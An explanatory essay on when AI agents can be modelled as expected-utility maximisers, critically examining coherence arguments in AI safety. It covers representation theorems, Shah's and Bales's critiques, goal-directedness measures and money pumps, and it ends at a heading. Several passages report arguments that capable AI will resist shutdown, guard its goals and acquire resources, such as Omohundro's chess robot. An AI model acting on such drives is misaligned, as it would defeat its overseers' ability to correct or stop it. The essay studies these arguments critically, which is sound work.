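# When an AI agent can be modelled with a utility function and a probability distribution

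## What it means to give an agent a utility function and a probability distribution

Expected utility theory is a mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty that describes an agent by two functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a probability distribution gives each possible state of the world a number for how likely the agent thinks it is. The agent chooses the act with the highest probability-weighted average of utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to cases where nobody knows the probabilities. It is now the standard model of a decision-maker in economics. Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use it to explain, predict and prescribe choices.

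Arguments that a capable AI system will gather resources or resist shutdown often rest on the assumption that the system maximises expected utility. This can be a harmless simplification, but sometimes the whole argument depends on the assumption and it is false of the system in question. To tell which is the case, we need to know exactly what the assumption means, and people have used the same words to mean different things.

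### The purchasing agent

Suppose a firm lets a software agent buy its computing capacity, and two suppliers have made offers. Contract X is worth 10 to the agent if the supplier delivers on time and 0 if the supplier is late. Contract Y is worth 7 for certain.

| | X's supplier is on time | X's supplier is late |
|---|---|---|
| Sign contract X | 10 | 0 |
| Sign contract Y | 7 | 7 |

Let p be the agent's credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, that X's supplier will be on time. The expected utility of X is 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p, and the expected utility of Y is 7 whatever p is. So the agent chooses X when p is above 0.7 and Y when p is below it. At exactly 0.7, the two are equally good.

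Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the general formula for an act a:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(sₐ), summing over every state s in S

Here S is the set of possible states of the world, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in state s, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent performs action a in state s.

The numbers 10, 7 and 0 measure utility, not dollars. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, points out that most people would rather have $1,000,000 than an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing, though the two have the same average payout. Similarly, if one late delivery loses the firm a client, the money saved on X may be a poor guide to how a purchasing agent ranks a risky X against a safe Y. The modeller therefore cannot take utilities directly from prices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived them from the agent's preferences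 between gambles.

### The four axioms

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The notation A ≽ B means that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B. The agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and it is indifferent when both hold. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

1. Completeness. For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Of any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
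2. Transitivity. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences do not run in circles.
3. Continuity. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. A good enough chance of the best option beats the middle one, and a bad enough chance does not.
4. Independence. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the preference as it was.

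*Preferences and Utility* lists six axioms instead of four. One of them, which the textbook nicknames "no fun in gambling", makes the agent indifferent between a lottery over lotteries and the single lottery with the same overall odds. The four-axiom version does not need this axiom because it treats the two lotteries as the same object.

Each axiom excludes agents that someone could build. Transitivity excludes an agent with cyclic preferences, which can arise if it compares one pair of suppliers on price, another on speed and the third on reliability. Such an agent may pay for a series of trades that returns it to the supplier it started with. Continuity excludes an agent that refuses X unless it is certain that X will not be late. Refusing all risk of lateness is odd when buying cloud computing, but perhaps not when buying oxygen for a hospital. *Preferences and Utility* defends completeness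 on the ground that an agent has to act, and by acting it at least implicitly prefers one option. But an agent that must choose may choose arbitrarily, and an arbitrary choice is weak evidence of a preference.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. In 1953, Maurice Allais presented a puzzle with two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the second. But the second choice differs from the first only by replacing an 89% chance of $1 million, which both options shared, with an 89% chance of nothing. Under independence, that change should not affect which option a person prefers.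 No utility function fits both preferences, since the first requires 0.11·u($1m) to be greater than 0.10·u($2.5m) + 0.01·u($0) and the second requires it to be smaller.

The axioms don't define what "prefer" means for software. Bales reads preferences as dispositions, so A ≻ B means that the agent would choose A over B if it had the choice. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* treats them as judgements about which act better promotes good outcomes, which are closely tied to choices but not identical to them. Bales's reading is more convenient for predicting a machine's behaviour.

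### What the theorem proves

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for a finite set of outcomes. If the agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that A ≽ B exactly when the probability-weighted average of u under A is at least as great as under B. The converse holds too: an agent with such a function satisfies all four. A result of this form is a representation theorem, and an agent whose preferences meet the axioms is coherent. (The same word covers credences that obey the axioms of probability.)

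The proof also shows how to find the utilities. *Preferences and Utility* defines the utility of any outcome o between the best and the worst as the probability p at which the agent would be indifferent between o and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity, with the other axioms, ensures that such a p exists. Replacing each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery gives an overall chance of the best outcome, which equals the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by that average.

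For the purchasing agent, the best outcome is a punctual X and the worst is a late X. By the recipe, giving Y a utility of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 means that the agent is indifferent between Y and a 70% chance of a punctual X, with a late X otherwise. The utility of 7 and the threshold of 0.7 therefore record the same fact about the agent. We can use the model to predict a choice only once a new offer comes in. Suppose a third supplier offers an even chance of Y's result or a punctual X. The expected utility of that offer is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5, so the agent should choose it over Y, and also over X unless its credence in punctual delivery is above 0.85. If the agent chooses otherwise, it violates at least one axiom.

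The choice of 0 and 10 as endpoints was arbitrary. Levine states the uniqueness half of the theorem as saying that u is fixed only up to replacement by au + b, with a positive. Temperature scales can be changed in the same way. If we multiply every utility by 3 and subtract 5, the outcomes have utilities 25, −5 and 16. The agent now takes X when 25p − 5(1 − p) exceeds 16, which still means when p exceeds 0.7. Every permitted change preserves the ratios of differences between utilities, so Y stays seven-tenths of the way up from a late X to a punctual one. But ratios of the utilities themselves depend on where the zero is placed, so we can't conclude that a punctual X is infinitely better than a late one because 10 is infinitely many times 0. Nor does the theorem give any meaning to a comparison between one agent's 7 and another's.

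Ranking the outcomes is not enough, though. Squaring the original numbers gives 100, 0 and 49, which keeps the three outcomes in the same order but lowers the threshold to 0.49. The gaps between utilities reflect the agent's attitude to risk, so a modeller who knows only how an agent ranks the outcomes does not yet have a utility function in this sense.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which suits a roulette wheel. But an agent making a purchase usually isn't given the probability that a supplier will be on time, and two well-informed buyers could disagree about it. Savage's theorem covers this case. He started from preferences over acts, where an act fixes an outcome for each state of the world, as each row of the table above does. (Thoma traces the standard use of such tables to his work.) He derived both a utility function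 and a probability distribution from preferences that satisfy his own axioms.

An agent's choices between bets reveal its credences. Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays a prize if the supplier is on time and one that pays the same prize if the supplier is late. If it picks the first, it treats punctuality as more likely. Comparing the bet on punctuality with a bet on a fair ten-sided die gives a number. If the agent is indifferent between winning when the supplier is on time and winning when the die lands on any of eight chosen faces, its credence in punctuality is 0.8. Savage did not use dice, and instead assumed that the agent can divide the world into events as small as the comparison needs.

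The method assumes that the prize is worth the same in either state, which may be false. If a late delivery would leave the firm short of cash, the agent may prefer a cash bet on lateness without thinking lateness likely. More generally, a few observed choices fit many pairs of utility function and probability distribution. An agent that signs X could have a credence of 0.8 and the utilities in the table, for an expected 8 against 7. It could also have a credence of 0.6 and value a punctual X at 12, for an expected 7.2 against 7. Levine gives the general result that, without further assumptions, behaviour does not jointly determine an agent's goal and its picture of the world.

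The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that even when an agent has a full set of preferences satisfying Savage's axioms, the functions derived from them need not be its actual beliefs and desires, and some other formula might match its psychology better. It still favours treating the functions as the agent's beliefs and desires, because this best explains the preferences. That seems reasonable for a human being, but when engineers can inspect a software agent's internals, they can check whether it is true.

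### Computing, behaving as if, and ought

The firm's engineers could build the purchasing agent to store a table of utilities, estimate p, and explicitly calculate and compare expected utilities. Or they could give it a rule that contains no utilities, such as signing X if the supplier delivered at least eight of its last ten orders on time and signing Y otherwise. If we treat the track record as a credence, the second agent makes the same choices between X and Y as the first. An as-if model is accurate if it matches the agent's choices, however the agent arrives at them.

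Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates how little an as-if claim implies about an agent. A hospital administrator named Robert, who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows, accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and never faces one in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life and a price of $590,000 equally well. Robert may never have thought of putting a price on a life, and the idea might horrify him.

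A common objection to expected utility theory is that no real agent could do the calculations. The objection is strong against the claim that agents compute expected utilities in full. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of a decision theory textbook, describes a robot with opinions about just 50 independent propositions. Without shortcuts, the robot would need 2⁵⁰ records, over a quadrillion, to store its credences, and as many again for its utilities. The objection is weaker against the claim that agents only act as if they maximized expected utility, because habits and rules of thumb can pick the best act without any calculation. The chapter adds that calculating itself takes time and effort, so one of the available acts will generally have a higher expected utility than stopping to calculate. Intractability is still a problem for the as-if claim, however, because the robot must somehow pick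 the right act across a huge range of situations, and for many problems every way of doing so requires a lot of computation.

The implication also fails in the other direction. Suppose a purchasing agent computes expected utilities every time without arithmetic errors, but its estimate of p drifts between 0.65 and 0.75 with the wording of the supplier's email. On the same evidence, it signs X in the morning and Y in the afternoon. No single credence and utility function reproduces both choices.

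Whether an agent ought to maximise expected utility is a separate question from whether it does. It could be true that everyone should, even though hardly anyone does; *Bounded Rationality* calls it a commonplace in economics and psychology that real people are not expected utility maximisers. The two questions are easily confused when an argument moves between fields. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay critical of how AI safety researchers use these results, observes that philosophers have used money-pump arguments (arguments that an agent breaking some axiom can trade itself into a loss) to show that rationality requires the axiom, whereas AI safety writers have used them to show that advanced systems will satisfy it. The second conclusion needs a further reason to think that the system will be rational in that respect.

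### How the assumption entered AI safety

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improvement pushes systems of any design towards the architecture in von Neumann's work on economics. In his *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he conceded that it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms. He offered what he considered a stronger argument, that a system that breaks the axioms has "vulnerabilities", meaning places where it uses up resources for no benefit by its own standards.

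One of Omohundro's examples was a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours at a stretch, every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed this flaw because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. He thought a self-improving machine would anticipate all its possible vulnerabilities and remove them before anything exploited them, so he expected the rational agent of economics to describe machines better than it describes people.

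In *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in 2007 and published in 2008, Omohundro concludes that such systems will protect their utility functions, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract those tendencies. In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which will try to stop anyone from switching it off because it can't win games while it is off.

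In the talk, Omohundro also moves between two readings of the assumption. He first says the theorem shows that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or else be open to exploitation. A few minutes later he says it is critical for the system to represent its utility function explicitly and to guard it. The second claim does not follow from the first. He argues for it separately, on the grounds that a system expecting to rewrite itself needs a clear statement of its goals so that later versions will serve them. That may be right, but it is a conjecture about engineering, and no representation theorem supports it. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, makes the related point that even if every other kind of decision process is exploitable, it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser.

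Yudkowsky developed the argument in the following decade, and most people in the field know it in his version. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he argues that anyone who avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour can be viewed as having a matching kind of coherence, and that a large family of theorems leads to utilities and probabilities in this way. His claim throughout is about outward behaviour. Bales, who sets the argument out in premises, also keeps to the as-if reading, but he adds a condition that earlier versions mostly left unstated: knowing that an AI behaves as if it maximises expected utility has to help someone predict what it will do.

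### What a valid approximation is valid for

No real agent satisfies the axioms everywhere, so the useful question is whether the model is close enough. *Bounded Rationality* gives the usual defence of models in general, that they are for finding robust patterns and need not get every detail right. Whether a model is close enough depends on the range of situations in which it is meant to match the agent, and on the conclusion someone wants to draw from the match.

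The agent with the eight-out-of-ten rule shows why both are needed. The expected-utility model fits its original choices between X and Y perfectly. But if Y's supplier improves the offer until Y is worth 9, and X has a record of eight on-time deliveries in ten, then X's expected utility is 8 and the model predicts that the agent will switch to Y. The agent still signs X, because its rule ignores Y's value. The approximation was valid only for situations in which Y had its original value.

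The conclusion matters even inside the original range. Suppose Y is still worth 7, X's supplier still delivers on time eight times in ten, and someone offers to sell the agent a perfect forecast of whether the supplier will be on time. With the forecast, an expected utility maximiser would sign X when delivery will be on time and Y otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 instead of 8. It would therefore give up as much as 1.4 units of utility for the forecast. The rule-following agent has no use for a forecast and would give up nothing, so the model correctly predicts which contract the agent signs but overestimates how much it would give up for information.

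Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but says a machine much more capable than its observers might have no lapses they can detect, and so would look coherent to them. This claim also covers a limited range of situations, those in which the observers would spot a lapse if there were one. Someone who has watched the purchasing agent choose among ordinary contracts and concludes that it would resist shutdown is applying the model to situations in which nobody has observed the agent's choices.

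## Choosing the outcomes so that the model rules something out

The table for the purchasing agent listed three results: a punctual X, a late X, and Y. The modeller chose that list, since expected utility theory does not supply one. A longer list could also have recorded who signed, on which day, and after how many emails. The choice matters because a sufficiently detailed list lets the model fit any behaviour, so the model no longer predicts what the agent will do.

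### A utility function for every agent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed in 2018 that any behaviour can be modelled as maximising expected utility if the outcomes are complete histories, meaning full records of everything an agent observes and does. The utility function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it in fact does, and 0 to the rest. The agent's own behaviour is then certain to score 1, the maximum, so the agent maximises expected utility whatever its credences.

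One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. A robot that wanted to twitch might guard its power supply so that it could continue, but this one stops when its battery dies. The utility function that matches its behaviour then turns out to have favoured a dead battery at that moment. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, Fernandez (2019) accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a utility function of this kind, but says such a function is about as good a theory of the robot as "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it".

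The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still holds. Its axioms restrict an agent only when the same outcome appears in more than one choice, so that an observer can compare what the agent did each time. A complete history includes the choice itself, so no history appears in more than one choice.

Suppose the purchasing agent places ten orders, each with either X's supplier or Y's. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and for each one, some utility function over histories makes it the only optimal sequence. Learning that the agent maximises a utility function over histories therefore rules out none of them.

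We can also describe the outcomes more coarsely, by which discount the firm earns, if any. X's supplier gives the firm a year's discount if it receives at least seven of the ten orders, and Y's supplier makes the same offer. The firm can therefore end up with a discount from X's supplier, a discount from Y's supplier, or no discount, and the agent can reach any of these end states. If the agent strictly prefers one of them to the other two, every sequence of orders that leads to a different one is suboptimal.

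| End state the agent likes best | Orders sent to X | Sequences that reach it | Sequences excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount from X | 7 to 10 | 176 | 848 |
| No discount | 4 to 6 | 672 | 352 |
| Discount from Y | 0 to 3 | 176 | 848 |

These exclusions depend on knowing which state the agent likes best. If the modeller infers that from the same ten orders, every sequence fits the model again, because whichever state the agent reached could have been its favourite. A second batch of ten orders does test the model if the agent's ranking stays fixed, because the agent should then reach the same state again. An agent that flipped a fair coin for every order would end two batches in the same state about 49% of the time, and ten batches about 1.5% of the time. The preference also has to be strict, because an agent that didn't care which discount the firm got could place its orders in any sequence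 and still fit the model.

### Bales's premise that the model must be informative

Bales's version of the argument relies on the premise that the model helps predict what an AI will do. He concludes that this premise is false as it stands, because a modeller can freely choose both the probabilities and the utilities.

His illustration is an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent's preferences look cyclic if the outcomes are just the fruits, but they contain no cycle if each outcome also includes the time. The agent may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3, in which case each penny bought something it wanted.

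Bales's remedy is to limit the utility functions that a modeller may attribute to the system, and to have evidence that the system fits those limits. The evidence could come from how current training methods work, or from a general argument that capable systems have fairly simple goals. But people liked the original argument because it seemed to give predictions from almost no assumptions, and the repaired argument needs substantial knowledge of the system. Bales also wonders whether most of the predictive power might come from that knowledge rather than from the formal model. If we already know that an agent wants the discount from X and is competent at getting what it wants, we can predict a good deal without the model. The model is still useful when the agent has to weigh chances against each other, such as when it is deciding whether to buy a forecast of X's punctuality.

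There are three common proposals for limiting the utility functions, and each takes something for granted about the agent.

### Ranking end states only

One proposal is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on how the world got there, as with the three end states in the table. This blocks Shah's construction as long as the description of the state contains no record of what the agent did. But the firm's order log is also part of the world. If the description includes the log, a utility function can assign a different value to each of the 1,024 sequences, and the model again rules nothing out. The modeller therefore has to specify which features of the state can affect utility.

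This assumes that the agent cares about results and not about its own conduct, which is false of some systems that people want to build. A purchasing agent trained to refuse bribes, for example, may turn down an order that would leave the firm better off in every respect on the list. In a model restricted to end states, this refusal counts as a mistake. Adding "took a bribe" to the outcomes makes it count as a preference, and the model then predicts that the agent will refuse the next bribe too.

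No representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences concern end states. Evidence that they do has to come from facts about the agent, such as its developers having scored it on results. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but argues that systems with ordinary preferences face some pressure to become more goal-directed.

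### Checking what the agent would have done

Another proposal requires the utility function to fit what the agent would do in other circumstances as well as what it did. Suppose an agent has a fixed habit of sending two orders to X and then one to Y. Over ten orders it sends seven to X and earns X's discount, just as an agent that wanted the discount might. If a clerk redirects the first order to Y, the agent keeps to its habit, sends six of the remaining nine orders to X, and misses the discount by one. An agent that wanted the discount, and knew about the redirected order, would switch one of its later Y orders to X.

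This is strong evidence, and it is easier to get from software than from people because engineers can restore a copy of the agent and rerun it with one thing changed. They have to assume that the change altered the agent's situation without altering its goals.

Counterfactual evidence alone doesn't make the model rule anything out. Shah's utility function covers every history, including the one in which the clerk steps in, and it assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do there. The requirement rules something out only when the modeller uses a coarse list of outcomes, in which X's discount with the clerk's interference counts as the same outcome as X's discount without it.

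### Penalising complicated utility functions

The remaining proposal keeps the rich outcomes and penalises complex utility functions. Fernandez considers a system goal-directed if modelling it as an expected utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. A Python program that predicts the twitching robot could print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the world, considered every possible movement and picked the one with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. The utility model is more efficient for a chess program, since most people will predict its moves better by asking what they would play if they wanted to win than by working through the source code by hand.

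An "efficient" model can be one that a particular observer can use with little effort or one that is short when written as a program, and a model can meet either standard without meeting the other. Shah replied to Fernandez that for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. This doesn't make their laptops more dangerous. Program length depends less on the observer, because changing the programming language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can be large relative to the evidence. A list of the purchasing agent's ten choices takes ten bits, and hardly any program that models suppliers and discounts would be shorter, so ten choices are far too few for this test.

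Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal that it pursues. Each kind of description gets a prior probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

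They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle's goal was one of the four balloons, and it could make mistakes at an unknown rate. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the kind of cell in front of the triangle and its previous move. With 24 combinations of cell and previous move, and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. In the results below, a lower score means that the description gave the observed moves a higher probability, by a factor of about 2.7 for each point.

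| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for magenta, then turned to green (one fixed goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path (goal may change) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
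| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by about 940 to 1. The method can also recognise an inefficient agent. The triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed to reach the blue balloon, but its route still favours the agent description by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have taken the triangle there.

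The result for the path that turned from magenta to green depends heavily on which descriptions the observer allows. The device description wins by a huge margin if the goal must stay fixed, but the agent description wins by an even larger one if the goal may change. For the random moves, a description on which all four moves were always equally likely would score 138.6, slightly better than either candidate. So a verdict of "device" may mean only that the rules fitted slightly less badly than the goals.

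The penalty also depends on the prior. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that penalises devices for the computing time they need. Their framework doesn't count the computing time agents use to plan, so under that prior almost everything may be classified as an agent. They suggest doubling the complexity penalty on goals to compensate. The correction is sensible, but nothing about the observed system determines its size. They accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

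Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, object that the earlier method had only worked in small grid worlds, and propose one that is easier to compute. They take the probability of getting a policy by picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it, and divide that by the probability of picking the same policy at random. A stricter version uses rewards that are close to zero in most states. In small artificial environments, the policies that scored as goal-directed tended to keep more states within reach and to spend less time standing still. Xu and Rivera also trained a classifier on the internal activations of a language model, Llama 2 7B, and it could tell whether the model had been fine-tuned on one random word-piece per text or on all of them. This result is about how the model was trained, which is still far from showing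 whether it has goals.

A commenter on Fernandez's essay raises a practical objection that applies to all these measures. To find out whether the expected-utility model predicts a system best, someone has to work out how the system behaves and compare that with the model. If the worry is that the system will deceive people, the same work might show directly whether it will. The objection is weaker when people test the model in situations that are easy and safe to set up, then use it to predict behaviour in one that is difficult or dangerous. But that prediction relies on the agent keeping the same goals in both kinds of situation.

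### Whether outcomes have to be complete worlds

On a common view, an agent really ranks complete states of the universe, and a list of three end states is only a stand-in for them. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, calls this view "reductive utility" and argues against it from within the expected-utility tradition. According to this view, the possible worlds are roughly the possible physical configurations of the universe, a utility function gives each of them a number, and a computer could calculate that number to any accuracy from a description of the world.

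One problem is that we then have to define everything the agent cares about in terms of physics. To rank worlds by whether the firm gets its discount, we would need to specify which arrangements of particles count as firms and discounts. If the agent later learned that particles were not fundamental, it would need a new utility function.

Demski also objects that the reductive view requires utility functions to be computable, which rules out some preferences that are easy to understand. Suppose an agent may push a button on any day it likes. Pushing it at some point is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. If we write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and a 0 on every other day, a program can output 10 as soon as it finds a 1. But if the string is all zeros, the program can never stop and output −10, because the next digit might be a 1. This utility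 function is therefore not computable, since a computable one has to settle on an answer after reading finitely many digits.

His alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework the values belong to events, such as "the supplier is late", and nobody has to assume that complete worlds exist. The main constraint is that the value of an event must be the average of the values of its parts, weighted by probability. For two events A and B that cannot both happen,

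V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

For instance, signing X divides into signing X and getting the delivery on time, worth 10, and signing X and getting it late, worth 0. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to on-time delivery, signing X is worth 8, as before.

The button also becomes manageable. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1/2 that it will never push, 1/4 that it will push on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. After n days without a push, its credence that it will ever push is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). The value of its situation is 20 times that credence, minus 10. This is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. The agent can calculate all of these numbers, though it could never calculate the utility of the world in which it never pushes. (Such an agent would in fact push the button at once, since pushing is worth 10.)

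A reviewer whose response was published with the essay agrees that physics is the wrong vocabulary for preferences, but denies that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework solves the problem, because a solution would have to specify the language in which the agent frames events and how it revises the values of those events as it learns. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and shows that the button example does not generalize. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. This process is easy to simulate for any number of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant. No program can compute that number, so the agent cannot calculate the value of the event either.

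Demski later conceded that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by bundling computability with the claim that utilities attach to worlds. This does not undermine his case for events, because a modeller can list discounts, deliveries and contracts without a theory of how they reduce to particles. But attaching utilities to events instead of worlds does not by itself make the model predictive, because "the agent acts exactly as it does" is also an event. Shah's construction still works if the framework lets an agent attach all its value to that event.

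### Calculating the utilities from the preferences

Even with a good list of outcomes, a modeller has to find the utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees that they exist, but with infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible delivery time, it does not in general give a method for finding them. Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* proves that a method exists if the preferences satisfy the usual axioms and one further condition. For every simple gamble, meaning one with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities, there must be a procedure that lists everything the agent strictly prefers to that gamble, and another that lists everything it likes strictly less. There is then a computable utility function, which a program with access to the preferences can calculate.

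The program assigns utility 0 to a bad outcome and 1 to a good one. To estimate the utility of contract Y, it first compares Y with an even chance of the good outcome or the bad one. If the agent prefers Y, Y's utility is above 0.5, so the next comparison uses a 75% chance of the good outcome. If the agent prefers that gamble, Y's utility is between 0.5 and 0.75. After ten halvings, the range is less than a thousandth wide. The procedures can confirm a strict preference but can never confirm an exact tie, so the program narrows the range around the point of indifference using only strict preferences. If a comparison is a tie, the program may have to skip it and try one nearby.

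The theorem does not cover the button because Lopez-Wild requires preferences to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in a gamble never reverses a strict preference. The agent values a world where the button is pushed after a million years at 10 and the world where it is never pushed at −10, even though the digits describing the two worlds are the same for the first million years.

Other limits matter more in practice. The result covers gambles with known chances, and Lopez-Wild leaves open whether a similar one holds for Savage's theorem, which also has to recover the probabilities. Proving the converse, that a computable utility function yields preferences of the required kind, takes an extra assumption about the set of outcomes. The result also doesn't guarantee that the calculation will finish in a useful time. And it takes the set of outcomes as given, so if the modeller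 has chosen a bad set, the computed utilities will still be wrong.

### What to settle before fitting anything

The modeller makes the following decisions before fitting utilities to an agent's choices. In the example, someone wants to know whether the purchasing agent would resist being switched off.

1. **The question.** Phrase it so that some observable behaviour would answer it. "Is the agent rational?" is too vague. "Will the agent interfere if a clerk tries to switch it off?" is not.
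2. **The outcomes.** List the results that bear on the question, and treat histories that differ in other ways as the same outcome. Here the list includes the discounts. It should include "the agent is still running" only if there is evidence that the agent values this for its own sake, because otherwise the modeller has assumed the answer.
3. **The time horizon.** Say when the outcomes count. If nothing after the tenth order counts, an agent that wants X's discount has no reason to mind a shutdown after that order. If next year's orders count as well, it may have one. The same ranking of discounts can therefore support opposite predictions.
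4. **The evidence for the list and the horizon.** It should come from somewhere other than the choices that the model is meant to explain, such as a record of what the developers rewarded in training.
5. **A behaviour that would count against the model.** Describe something the agent could do that no permitted utility function would make optimal, such as ending two identical batches of orders in different states when the agent's preferences are strict. Then look for a situation in which a simple habit and the supposed goal lead to different choices, as with the redirected order. If no possible behaviour would count against the model, shorten the list of outcomes and start again, because the fit would succeed whatever the agent did.

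## Whether avoiding sure losses requires a utility function

An agent can fail to have a utility function if the list of outcomes is short enough for some behaviour to contradict the model. Many writers on AI safety still expect capable agents to have one. They argue that an agent that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, and that a competent agent would not do this. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

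The usual evidence that avoiding sure losses requires a utility function is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. An agent can violate one axiom of expected utility theory and satisfy the rest, so each axiom needs its own pump. The pumps differ in what they assume about the agent's foresight and memory, and nobody has found one for the continuity axiom.

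### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells an example from 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays much more. He prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. So A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and the dean charges him $20 for each swap.

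| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

The candidate has the contract he started with and $60 less, and he would now pay for C again.

This candidate considers one trade at a time. If he knows about all three offers in advance, he can reason backwards from the last one. Once he has B he will pay for A, so at the second offer he is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A, $60 poorer. He prefers C, so he stops after one trade. He then has C and is $20 poorer, which he likes better than A, so the pump fails. Gustafsson regards this as a fair defence, because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be irrational. A convincing pump has to work on an agent that knows the whole set-up.

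One that does puts the payment first. The candidate holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one:

1. Pay $20 to keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free.
3. Swap A for C, free.

At the third offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. At the second offer he foresees this, so he is choosing between B and C, and he takes B. At the first offer he foresees that refusing leads to B. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept A without paying.

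He could avoid the loss by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. But when the third offer comes, he has to turn down C in favour of A, although he prefers C and could have it. The case against cyclic preferences is therefore strong, because an agent that has them must either lose money in this tree or act against one of its preferences.

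Transitivity also rules out some preferences that don't form a cycle. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, yet be indifferent between A and C. If it starts with C and considers each trade on its own, it pays $1 for B and another $1 for A. It then accepts $1 to go back to C, since any payment breaks a tie, and ends up with what it started with, minus $1. If the agent can't compare A with C, the last step may fail, because $1 may not be enough to make it switch. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity assumes completeness, so its force depends heavily on whether there is also a money pump against incomplete preferences.

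### Gaps and how to detect them

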